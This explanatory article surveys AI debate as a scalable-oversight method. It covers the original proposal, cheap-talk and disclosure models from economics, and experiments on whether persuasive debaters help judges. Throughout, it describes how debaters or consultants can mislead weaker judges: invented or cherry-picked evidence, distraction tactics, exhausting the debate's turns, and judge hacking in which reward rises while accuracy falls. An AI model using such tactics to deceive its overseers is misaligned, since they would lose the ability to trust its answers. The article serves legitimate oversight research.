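# Persuasion and truth in AI debate: can debaters mislead judges who have no verified evidence?

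## What is AI debate, and why should truth win?

AI debate is a way to get correct answers from AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, or one criticises the other's answer, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and decides. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*, mainly as a way to train AI systems, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Experiments since then have given mixed results, according to a review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

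### Approval as a reward

Training by trial and error needs a score for each attempt. The rules of the board game Go supply one, but no rule scores a summary or a piece of advice, so developers use human approval instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model trains to raise the predicted rating. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) gives the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip, which is hard to define in a formula but easy for an observer to recognise.

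Human ratings are expensive. Developers also usually collect them in advance, so the ratings lag behind the model in training (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*). Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with an AI judge, which can score many kinds of task without engineers writing a separate reward for each. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think it natural that one generation of models might judge the next.

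Either way, the rater has to be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's 2019 debate research by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, compares relying on a rater who can't to hiring a physicist and paying them by how good their answers look to a layperson, which gives the physicist an incentive to be lazy and wrong. It also cites a real case in which an agent in a three-dimensional simulator learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the flat video clip the human rater saw.

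Raters may also mark down a correct answer because they cannot follow it, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). Kovařík and Carey note that some moves by AlphaGo, the Go program, looked like mistakes to human experts. Wrong answers that look right are a greater worry for safety. If raters cannot tell true from false, RLHF will train models to sound truthful without being so, according to Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Using an AI judge does not remove the problem. A model trained against a judge with no reference answer can learn to make incorrect answers more convincing but no more accurate, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). Winning approval through the judge's errors is called judge hacking, and its usual sign is a reward that rises while accuracy falls. The wider problem of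 supervising systems more capable than their supervisors is called scalable oversight.

### The debate game

Irving and colleagues proposed setting a second system of equal ability against the first. Both debaters receive the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries only to maximise its chance of winning. The judge might be told to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing". A single model can play both sides and improve by competing with itself, as Go programs do. After training, it can give its opening answer without a debate.

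"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali because it is warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The debaters raise both the passport problem and its solution, so the judge doesn't have to think of either.

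The full case for any answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows only one path through it. With strong players that path can be enough, since each picks the best reply available. A novice cannot evaluate a professional's moves in Go but can count the score at the end. (For an idealised game with perfect players, Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle far harder questions than the judge could check alone.)

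The case for truth winning depends on the original proposal's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact an opponent might bring up, while the rules let the opponent win by refuting a single point. If the claim holds, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Many later experiments assign the sides instead, so one debater must argue for the wrong answer.

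Irving and colleagues said that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. The answer probably varies with the subject. Kovařík and Carey observe that in algebra or Go it is easy to establish who won, so the most convincing answer is also the most accurate, whereas in a debate about restaurants or immigration policy a lie can be compelling.

The 2018 paper itself raises an obvious objection, that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. Irving and colleagues considered making the contest less competitive by rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest. They concluded that this would make things worse, because nobody has a definition of honesty to score by, so the debaters could collude on consistent lies. They also pointed out that systems can already learn to game their reward in ordinary training. Protection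 against deception therefore depends on rivalry between the debaters. The opponent must be strong enough to expose a falsehood, and the judge must be able to recognise that it has been exposed.

### Persuading a judge and informing one

To test whether an opponent helps, experimenters compare debate with a procedure that has no opponent, usually consultancy. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. A single model, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time. The judge can ask questions, but nobody argues against the consultant. A simpler comparison is the naive baseline, which is the judge's accuracy when shown only the question and the possible answers.

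The two measurements that matter here are persuasiveness and judge accuracy. Persuasiveness is how often a judge picks the answer a debater argues for, whether or not it is correct. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports it as a win rate or as an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. Measuring persuasiveness requires no answer key, so it is an attractive training target for questions whose answers nobody can check. Judge accuracy is how often the judge picks the correct answer, and measuring it does require a key.

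A debater can persuade a judge to accept a false answer. Suppose a judge must decide whether a town's bridge opened in 1931 or 1934, and the correct answer is 1934. The debater for 1931 says that a bronze plaque on the east pier carries that date. The debater for 1934 replies that the council was still paying the builders in 1933. The judge, who has seen neither the plaque nor the council's accounts, finds the plaque more concrete and picks 1931.

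The same thing can happen across a whole set of questions. Suppose a consultant argues 100 of them, 50 on the right side and 50 on the wrong side, and the judge agrees 30 times in the first group and 20 times in the second. The win rate is 50%. The judge is right 60 times, having accepted 30 true answers and resisted 30 false ones. Now improve the consultant's arguments until the judge agrees 40 times in each group. The win rate rises to 80% and accuracy falls to 50%, no better than a coin toss. If the improvement had helped only the true side, lifting agreement there from 30 to 45, the win rate would have been 65% and accuracy 75%. In general, with sides split evenly,

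accuracy = 50% + ½ × (agreement when the speaker is right − agreement when the speaker is wrong).

Greater persuasiveness helps or harms the judge depending on whether it benefits the debater arguing for the truth more than the one arguing against it. Proponents of debate hope that having an opponent will make it benefit the truthful side more.

### The pixel experiment

In 2018 language models were too weak to hold a real debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea with pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole digit, but the judge, a small image-recognition network, saw only a few of its pixels. The researchers had trained the judge to name digits from pixels chosen at random from the pen stroke, and it reached 59.4% accuracy with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

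In each game, one debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. In the main version, both named their digits at the start and then took turns revealing one stroke pixel at a time. The debater whose digit the judge network then rated more likely won. A search program, not a trained model, chose each debater's moves. Before each move, it ran 10,000 trial continuations and used the judge itself to score them. The liar got nine attempts per image, one for each wrong digit, and won if any of them worked.

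OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes a debate game about an image of a handwritten 5. The liar claimed it was a 6 and revealed pixels along the bottom curve, where the two digits look alike. The honest debater revealed pixels at the top right, where most 6s have no ink, and the judge chose 5.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar free to switch digits | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
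|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

People usually quote the figures in the last column, which somewhat overstate the benefit of debate. With both digits declared, the judge only has to compare two candidates, while the judge looking at random pixels chooses among ten. The middle column is a closer comparison because the debate judge also picks from all ten digits, and any wrong guess counts as a win for the liar. The gain is then 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. That is still a clear advantage for honesty, given that half the evidence comes from someone trying to mislead the judge. But the results don't include a consultant, meaning a lone debater who is either honest or lying, so they do not show how much of the gain came from having an opponent.

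Turn order had a small effect in the committed version. With six pixels, the honest side won 90.4% of games when the liar moved first and 87.4% when the honest side did. The successful lies clustered on particular digits, and it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected this was because their rules let debaters reveal only pixels with ink in them, so an honest debater couldn't point to the blank spot where an 8 would have had a line.

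The rule that matters more for unchecked claims is that debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not invent one, so all the evidence the judge saw was real. Irving and colleagues wrote that debate works only if the revealed material "cannot be a lie". Their example was a coin toss, which cannot be usefully debated if nobody ever reveals the coin. The 88.9% is therefore a result about debate with verified evidence. If the liar could have claimed there was ink wherever a 6 would have it, the judge could not have told the two drawings apart.

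In a second game, which they played only informally, two people looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it before a judge who could not see it. They could say anything, true or false, but each could also reveal one genuine pixel. Lying was very difficult. If Alice says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye and Bob knows the colour is wrong, he can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't, that counts in her favour. The option to reveal a single pixel can therefore deter lies throughout a long conversation, provided that the disputed point comes down to something a pixel can settle. Kovařík and Carey relied on the same reasoning when they based a mathematical model of debate on the pixel game. They allowed only truthful statements in it, reasoning that a debater does not benefit from lying if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can test and punish it.

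### Authentic, representative, and to the point

Outside such games, a judge receives sentences and quotations, and "checking the evidence" can mean checking whether it is authentic, whether it supports the conclusion, or whether it is representative. If the plaque on the bridge does not exist or carries a date other than 1931, the evidence is not authentic. If the plaque does read 1931 but marks the laying of the foundation stone, the evidence is authentic but does not support the conclusion that the bridge opened that year. If the plaque gives 1931 as the opening date, but the debater left out four other records that all give 1934, the evidence is real and relevant but not representative.

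Authenticity is the easiest of these to check automatically. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a question-answering system constrained to quote its sources word for word. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues gave their debaters similar tools, which marked the quotations that matched the text. A match proves only that the words appear in the source, and GopherCite did not check whether the sources themselves were reliable.

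Deciding whether a quotation supports an answer takes judgement. Menick and colleagues asked their raters whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true, which a careful reader can often decide from the quotation and the answer alone. But true statements can still lead to a false conclusion. In the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran, dishonest debaters often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made individually correct claims.

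It is harder to tell whether evidence is representative, because the reader of a quotation does not see what the debater left out. In *WebGPT*, an OpenAI project that trained a model to answer questions with web references, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) warned that their procedure rewarded cherry-picking, because the model gained by citing whatever raters would find convincing, whether or not it was fair. They suggested debate as a remedy, since an opponent can look for evidence on the other side. But Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters who stay accurate and reach the correct verdict can still choose which truths to show and how to frame them, and so shape what the judge learns besides the verdict.

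The rules of the pixel game guaranteed only that the pixels shown were real. The honest debater revealed some of what the liar left out, and the judge, which had been trained on random pixels, had to interpret pixels the debaters had chosen. The liar won 11.1% of the six-pixel games while showing only real pixels.

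## Why might a judge who cannot check claims be misled?

A debater who writes sentences can invent facts, whereas the liar in the pixel game could choose which pixels to show but could not forge one. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much a listener can learn from a speaker with something to gain, and their answer depends on whether the speaker can lie. They call the speech cheap talk if the speaker can say anything, true or false. If the speaker can hide facts but not misstate them, they call it disclosure, or persuasion with verifiable information.

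### Cheap talk

The standard model of cheap talk comes from Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. An informed sender advises a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Their interests overlap but do not coincide. Sobel and Crawford looked for equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour that neither party could improve on by changing course alone. In every one, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The closer the two parties' preferences, the better the receiver does. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in one of the proofs and repaired it; the theorem stands.)

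In an example adapted from *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024), an engineer advises a town on repairs to its bridge. The right sum is £0, £25,000, £50,000 or £75,000, and she would always like the town to spend £18,750 more than that. If the council believed every figure, an engineer who knew that the bridge needed no repairs would ask for £25,000. That is only £6,250 more than she wants, while the honest answer, £0, is £18,750 less. So the council can't take exact figures at face value.

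The council may still learn something from the engineer. Suppose it spends about £25,000 if she reports "lower half" and about £75,000 if she reports "upper half". If the bridge needs £25,000, she will say "lower half", because £75,000 is more than even she wants the council to spend.

A debater wants to win no matter how false the answer is. According to Wolitzky, cheap talk conveys nothing when the parties' interests are directly opposed, or when the sender always wants the same one of two actions. A consultant assigned to argue that a bridge opened in 1931 is in the second situation, because the consultant always wants the judge to choose that date.

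There is an exception when the receiver has more options. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. By saying which good is better, the seller raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and her claim is credible because she doesn't care which one the buyer takes. But she gains nothing by being honest, since a buyer who trusts her would be just as likely to buy if she named a good at random. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) makes the general point that if a sender does not care about the true state of the world, nothing the receiver does can make an informative strategy strictly better for her than an uninformative one.

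### Two debaters who can say anything

Adding an opponent does not solve this by itself. The derivation below illustrates the worst case, in which the judge's verdict depends only on what the debaters say, either debater can say anything regardless of the truth, and each wants only to win.

One debater argues for answer A and the other for answer B. Their options can be laid out in a table, with a row for every case the first debater could make and a column for every case the second could make. Each cell holds the probability that the judge picks A after hearing those two cases. The first debater wants this probability to be high, and the second wants it to be low.

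Now change the truth from A to B. No row or column disappears, because both debaters can still say everything they could say before. No cell changes either, because the judge hears the same words and has nothing else to go on. The debaters are therefore playing the same zero-sum game in both worlds. As Kovařík and Carey note, all equilibria of such a game give the same expected result, so A wins with some fixed probability *v* whether or not it is true. If A and B are equally likely to be true,

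accuracy = ½ × *v* + ½ × (1 − *v*) = ½.

The value of *v* does not affect how often A wins. If A wins 90% of the time because it is the catchier answer or its debater is far more skilled, it also wins 90% of the time when it is false.

Such a debate doesn't help the judge even when one answer is likelier from the start. If A is true with probability π, and the judge picks A with probability *v* whichever answer is true, accuracy is π*v* + (1 − π)(1 − *v*). This is linear in *v*, so it is highest when the judge always picks the answer that was likelier to begin with. A judge who knows that A is right in 70% of such cases can score 70% by ignoring the debate and always picking A. If the debaters persuade the judge to pick A only 60% of the time, accuracy drops to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%.

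The judge can still be misled when the debaters choose their own answers, as in the original proposal. If the judge leans at all towards A, both debaters choose A, whether or not it is true. If the judge leans neither way, both may choose the truth, but they would do equally well by choosing the same falsehood.

In some economic models, two senders reveal everything even though the receiver cannot check their claims. In one that Wolitzky describes, the receiver threatens to take an action both senders dislike if their reports disagree, so neither gains by lying alone. The judge of a zero-sum debate has no such threat, because any verdict that hurts one debater helps the other. Even where competition could help, it is not guaranteed to. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) points out that under cheap talk the receiver can always ignore one sender, so the outcome with a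 single sender remains possible after a second one arrives.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Real judges already know some relevant facts, so when a debater says something the judge recognises as false, the cells of the table do depend on the truth. Suppose that in one debate in five, somebody raises a point that the judge can settle from memory in favour of the right answer, and that the judge is right 50% of the time in the other debates. Accuracy is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. The debate is responsible for this gain only if the judge would not have thought of the point alone. In the holiday debate, the judge already knew about the passport, and Alice's contribution was to bring it up.

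Real debaters are also imperfect liars. The original claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie concerns what a liar can manage in practice, not what the rules allow. Kovařík and Carey describe how each assertion commits a debater to others. If one debater says that a brown patch in a photograph is a dog's ear and the other replies that it is a white cat's collar, each must keep the rest of the story consistent with that. A judge can catch a contradiction without any evidence. But a perfectly skilled liar arguing for a false answer would give the same speech an honest debater would give if that answer were true, with no contradictions to catch. Protection that depends on liars making mistakes should therefore weaken as debaters improve. Kovařík and Carey also expect a stronger debater to sometimes win from the weaker position, so a gap in skill can hide which side had the better case.

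A third possibility is to penalize lying. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) added a penalty for misreporting to the Crawford and Sobel model, with larger penalties for bigger lies. The penalty might come from random audits, the work of faking a record, or a dislike of lying. With no penalty the model is cheap talk, and as penalties increase without limit the sender comes close to telling the truth. In between, nearly every sender exaggerates. The receiver knows this and discounts every claim, so a sender who reported the truth would seem worse than she is. The receiver avoids being systematically fooled only because she knows how much to discount. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) extends the idea to two informed senders and a yes-or-no decision, which is close to the form of an AI debate. For any given decision, its senders prefer to have made the more truthful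 report.

A penalty deters a debater from lying only if the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain. Suppose, for illustration, that a lie raises the chance of winning from 50% to 80%, and that an auditor examines one debate in ten and always detects the lie. The expected gain is 0.3 of the prize, so the fine must exceed three times the prize. The auditor must be able to find out what is true, though only occasionally.

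### Facts that a speaker can prove

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or the law punishes false advertising. In every equilibrium Milgrom considered reasonable, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase.

The usual intuition starts with the best product. Suppose products are graded from 1 to 10, and each seller can show or withhold a certificate of the grade. The seller of a 10 shows it. Buyers then know that a seller who stays silent has a 9 at best, and probably much less, so the seller of a 9 shows the certificate too. The same reasoning applies to the 8, and so on, until buyers take silence to mean a 1. A sceptical buyer therefore learns the true grade from a single self-interested seller, even without a competitor.

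This works because Milgrom's buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, but a judge who sees three quotations from a long document can't tell whether a debater is doing the same. Milgrom also analysed a buyer who has time for only *k* of a larger number of facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the *k* most favourable facts, and the buyer, expecting this, assumes that every fact left out is no better than the worst one shown. She isn't misled, but she learns less. A buyer who took the selection as a fair sample would overrate the product.

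Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between such speakers helps a decision-maker. If she is well informed and strategically shrewd, competition may be unnecessary. If she is neither, competition is generally not enough, but when the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove her need to be either. This last result is encouraging for AI debate, where the debaters have directly opposed interests and the judge is by design less informed than they are. However, it applies to speakers with verifiable information, which is missing in the worst case above.

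A second invented example shows how much verification can help. Two debaters argue over a document that the judge cannot read, and software confirms that any quotation they use is genuine. The debater on the true side finds a supporting quotation with probability *p* = 0.8. The debater on the false side finds one that seems to support the wrong answer with probability *q* = 0.3. If only one debater has a quotation, the judge sides with that debater. Otherwise, the judge tosses a coin. If the two debaters' outcomes are independent, the cases are as follows.

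| Who has a quotation | Probability | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| True side only | 0.56 | always |
| False side only | 0.06 | never |
| Both | 0.24 | half the time |
| Neither | 0.14 | half the time |

Accuracy is 0.56 + ½ × 0.38 = 75%. In general it is ½ + (*p* − *q*)/2, so what counts is the gap between the two sides and not how much evidence there is. If a more capable debater learns to find a plausible quotation for the false side 80% of the time, accuracy is back to 50% although every quotation is genuine. On a subject where the source mostly repeats a common mistake, *q* may be larger than *p*, and the judge does worse than a coin. And if nobody checks the quotations, both debaters can always produce one, so *p* and *q* both equal 1 and the example turns into cheap talk. (Experiments with debaters who quote from hidden texts have since put the value of such checks to the test.)

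The judge would be right 75% of the time even without an opponent. If a single consultant is assigned the right side half the time, and the judge agrees when the consultant has a quotation and disagrees otherwise, the judge accepts 80% of true answers and rejects 70% of false ones, which averages to 75%. An opponent helps by doing something the judge can't do alone, such as showing that a quotation is taken out of context. If the honest debater can do that for half of the false side's quotations, *q* falls to 0.15 and accuracy rises to 82.5%.

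### Claims that an opponent can refute

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found that when speakers have conflicting interests, surprisingly little proof is enough if an opponent can use it to refute. Lipman (2002), in *Language and Economics*, gives an example that can be told as a lawsuit. A court must set damages at a whole number from 1 to 1,000. The plaintiff wants a high figure and the defendant a low one, and both know the true figure. The plaintiff has no evidence. The defendant cannot prove the true figure, but for each false figure has a document that rules out only that figure.

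The court has time for two messages. It can learn the exact amount if it hears the plaintiff's claim first and the defendant's reply second. It accepts the plaintiff's figure unless the defendant refutes it, and if he does, it awards the minimum. Lipman calls this rule "believe unless refuted". A plaintiff who exaggerates will be caught, so her best move is to name the true figure, which no document can refute. If the court instead took both messages from the defendant, who has documents, it could rule out only two figures, and at any equilibrium it would sometimes be left with 998 to choose from. Even 500 documents from him would serve the court less well than the plaintiff's unsupported claim followed by one document.

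Lipman and Seppi extended the rule to many speakers. The judge doesn't need to know what each speaker wants, as long as everyone gets a turn and, for any two conclusions, some speaker prefers the first and another prefers the second. The evidence must also meet a condition they call refutability. Roughly, whenever someone makes a false claim and meets the burden of proof for it, a speaker who knows the truth must be able to show evidence that contradicts it.

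An unverified claim can therefore be very informative if the other side could disprove it and has a reason to. This is also why the photograph game needed only one genuine pixel per player. But the disproof has to be reliable. If the defendant could forge documents, he could appear to refute the true figure as easily as a false one, and the plaintiff would get the minimum whatever she said. Lipman notes that where forgery is possible, a house deed proves only that the person has owned a home or that somebody has committed forgery.

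In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) studied cases where the judge has too little time to learn everything. In their model, five aspects of a question each favour one side or the other, and the right answer is the one that at least three of them favour. Debaters can't lie about an aspect, but the judge hears only two arguments in all. Glazer and Rubinstein counted how many of the 32 possible combinations lead the judge to the wrong answer.

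| Procedure | Mistakes in 32 |
|---|---|
| One speaker, who wins with any two favourable aspects | 10 |
| One speaker, best possible rule | 4 |
| Two speakers at once, best possible rule | 5 |
| Two speakers in turn, best possible rule | 3 |

Compared with hearing one debater alone, the judge does slightly worse when a rival speaks at the same time and slightly better when the rival has heard the first argument and can answer it. To get down to three mistakes, the judge must also follow an odd rule that makes the force of a reply depend on which argument it answers, even though all five aspects carry equal weight.

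Glazer and Rubinstein think that people do something similar. They asked 38 students in Tel Aviv how best to answer proof that education had declined in Bangkok, given a choice of equally solid evidence that it had improved in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half chose Manila. A debater who skips the nearest counterexample seems to admit that it would not help. But such habits are a crude substitute for the best rule. The simple rule "answer a Far Eastern city with a Far Eastern city" leads to seven mistakes.

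All the mistakes disappear if the first debater is allowed to make a claim that goes beyond the evidence. She claims that three aspects favour her, and the opponent wins only by proving that one of them does not, so again only one point of a broad claim is checked.

More recently, Heckett (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, studied how to design such rules with AI safety in mind. In one example, a politician verifies historical cases submitted by rival economists. The contest gives an advantage to an economist with more true cases to choose from, and the politician can gauge from the result how many each economist had.

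### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey applied the same kind of analysis to AI debate. In their model, feature debate, the world is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The debaters are asked for a quantity *f* that depends on those features. Both know the whole list. Each announces an answer, then they take turns revealing the value of one feature at a time until each has revealed *N*. The judge knows in advance how likely every possible world is, and uses the revealed features to work out an expected value of *f*. The debater whose answer is closer to that estimate wins.

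Debaters in the model never lie about a feature, because the judge could check it. Without that check, they could announce any values, and the model would reduce to cheap talk. The judge is also somewhat naive and updates on each feature as though nobody had selected it.

If the answer depends on *N* features or fewer, the debate finds the truth. Either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone, and nothing the opponent adds will then shift the judge's estimate. With *N* + 1 relevant features the guarantee disappears. In the worst case the error is as large as it can be, and for some questions the average error is ½ on a scale from 0 to 1. (Recursive debate, which follows only the disputed part of an argument, is an attempt to escape this limit, and obfuscated arguments are the chief obstacle to it.)

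Kovařík and Carey constructed three kinds of question on which debate goes wrong. Some are unfair because one side needs a longer proof than the other. For example, the honest debater may have to show that all 20 bolts in a bridge are perfectly sound when each side can make only 19 points, while the liar only has to talk about something else. If flawless bolts are rare, the judge will still expect a flaw when the debate ends, because the honest debater has had no chance to show the last bolt.

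Other questions are unstable, such as whether an odd number of 20 lamps are lit. The judge can only guess until they have seen every lamp, if each is equally likely to be on or off. If most lamps are usually off, each lit lamp the judge sees reverses the verdict, and the judge is confident in every verdict.

In the third kind, a liar creates a distraction by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The honest debater must then spend a turn explaining the solution, as happened in the passport exchange in the holiday debate. By raising enough such problems, or problems that take several turns to answer, the liar can use up the whole debate.

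The model's results are more favourable when the pieces of evidence are independent of one another. Kovařík and Carey measure belief in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false. On that scale, independent pieces of evidence add up. Each debater's best plan is to present the strongest pieces first, and the final error depends on what remains unsaid on either side. Suppose the true side has six records worth one unit each, the false side has two worth two units each, and each side presents one record per round. Together the records favour the truth by two units, which is a probability of about 88%. After two rounds the score is 2 against 4, and the judge gives the truth only 12%. The sides are level after four rounds, and the judge favours the truth only after the fifth. A short debate thus favours the side whose evidence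 is concentrated in a few strong pieces, even if the other side has more in total.

Debate can also do well when some features matter much more than others. Kovařík and Carey considered a version in which each feature has at most half the influence of the one before and debaters reveal values digit by digit. In this version, sixteen rounds are enough to keep the error within a sixteenth of the maximum range.

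Kovařík and Carey acknowledge that their model leaves out some ways a judge could be misled. A real judge may start with the wrong expectations, and debaters may exploit that. Debaters may also try bribes and threats, which they don't have to be able to carry out as long as the judge believes them.

One of their results lets designers detect likely errors without knowing the correct answer. In feature debate, whoever speaks last has an advantage, and the error is at least half the distance between the estimates that the two speaking orders produce. If swapping the order changes the result substantially, the debate is probably far from the truth. A result that stays the same can still be wrong, as in the bolt example, where the judge reaches the same wrong answer whoever goes first.

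## Do more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate?

Whether persuasiveness helps or harms a judge depends on which side gains more from it. Khan and colleagues made language models better at winning debates, without telling them which answers were correct, and the judge's accuracy rose. When they used the same methods to make a lone consultant more convincing, the judge's accuracy fell.

### The hidden stories

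Khan and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. The stories have a median length of roughly 5,000 words. Most date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so the judges were unlikely to know them. Only the debaters could read the story. In the main tests, the debaters and the model judge were the same model, so the experiment imitated an expert who has more information than the judge but does not reason better.

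The researchers wanted questions that were hard but had clear answers, so they kept only those that every reader with unlimited time got right and fewer than half of the readers with 45 seconds got right. They offered the judge two options, the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers had found most tempting.

Each debate had three rounds. In each round, the debaters wrote at the same time, so they could reply only to arguments from earlier rounds. They were told to make their case in the first round, attack their opponent's in the second and defend their own in the third. A debater could write at most 150 words per round and a consultant 300, so the judge read at most 900 words in either case. The limits mattered because model judges preferred longer arguments, even when those arguments were worse.

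Debaters could support their points with quotations. A program searched the story for the quoted words, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and marked each quotation as verified if it found an exact match and unverified if it did not. It did not check debaters' claims about what the quotations meant. Khan and colleagues told the judge to trust only verified quotations, but their first prompts had no effect. When they relabelled one debater's genuine quotations as unverified, the model judge's accuracy did not change. After they rewrote the prompt, accuracy dropped when they relabelled the honest debater's quotations and was high when they relabelled the liar's.

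### Making debaters more persuasive

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive without retraining the models, mainly by using best-of-N, in which a debater writes *N* versions of an argument and a scoring model keeps the most convincing one. GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, was both the scoring model and the main judge, and it could not read the story in either role. To score a version, it saw the argument next to a dummy reply, "My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong", and estimated how likely the judge was to agree with the debater. In a debate about how a narrator regards a man who claims to be an alien, it gave one version 99.98% and another 95.4%, so the debater used the first.

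They also tried having a second model with access to the story criticise an argument so that the debater could rewrite it. This helped too, but less than best-of-N did for the same number of model calls.

To measure persuasiveness, they held a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of optimisation. As in many chess tournaments, each debater met opponents with similar records. Each pair argued over 291 questions and then swapped sides, so that neither gained from having the easier answers. The researchers turned the win rates into Elo ratings, which predict the result of any match from the difference between two ratings:

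chance that debater 1 wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

A debater should win 50% of the time against an opponent with the same rating, 76% of the time with a 200-point lead, and 91% of the time with a 400-point lead.

Khan and colleagues also rated each debater separately on the debates in which it had the correct answer and those in which it had the wrong one. These two ratings determine judge accuracy when two copies of one model debate each other, because the judge is right whenever the copy with the correct answer wins. If *d* is the rating for arguing the right side minus the rating for arguing the wrong side,

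accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

More persuasive debaters make judges more accurate only if their skill at arguing for the correct answer improves more than their skill at arguing for a wrong one. Suppose a debater has a rating of 150 when it argues for the correct answer and −50 when it argues for a wrong one. With this 200-point gap, the judge is right 76% of the time. If optimisation raises the ratings to 350 and 150, the debater will beat many more rivals, but the judge will still be right 76% of the time because the gap is unchanged.

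In the tournament, models were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and the advantage was larger for models with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then had copies of each model debate each other on 400 new questions. The higher a model's rating, the more accurate the judge was. The same pattern appeared with two other model judges, although the weaker judges were less accurate throughout.

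Some of this reflects differences between the underlying models, which affected persuasiveness the most, but optimisation also mattered. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 came fourth when it chose from 16 versions of each argument, while GPT-4-Turbo came eleventh with no optimisation. Among debaters that used only best-of-N, accuracy still rose with persuasiveness.

### Debate against consultancy

The main comparison used GPT-4-Turbo, choosing the best of 16 versions, as both debater and consultant.

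| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model that could read the story scored 92.5%, while guessing from the question alone scored 48%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap. The 48% is no better than chance because the wrong answers were so tempting.

Fleming repeated the experiment in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* for about $60, using 40 questions and GPT-4-Turbo in every role. The judge was right 40% of the time without help, 82.5% after a debate and 85% after reading the story. With a consultant, it was right 97.5% of the time when the consultant was right and 32.5% when the consultant was wrong. That averages 65%, although Fleming's table gives 57.5%. With so few questions, the debate figure could easily be off by six points or more. Fleming ran the original code,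 so the judge should have had the same verified quotations. His study supports the finding that debate helps, but he turned best-of-N off, so it does not test whether more persuasive debaters make the judge more accurate.

### Why consultancy got worse

The formula in the first section implies that a judge becomes less accurate when a consultant's win rate rises more when arguing for wrong answers than for right ones.

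Khan and colleagues think optimisation hurt because models trained with RLHF already argue well for correct answers and badly for wrong ones, which leaves more room to improve their arguments for wrong answers. Optimisation may also let a model explore deceptive arguments.

A judge's accuracy can fall even if optimisation doesn't favour deception. Without optimisation, Fleming's consultant already won 97.5% of the time when it was right and 67.5% when it was wrong. If it gained 200 Elo points on both sides, which multiplies its odds of winning by about 3.2, it would win 99.2% of the time when right and 86.8% when wrong. The judge's accuracy would drop from 65% to 56%, because the consultant had almost no room to improve when it was right. Any consultant that always wins leaves the judge at exactly 50%.

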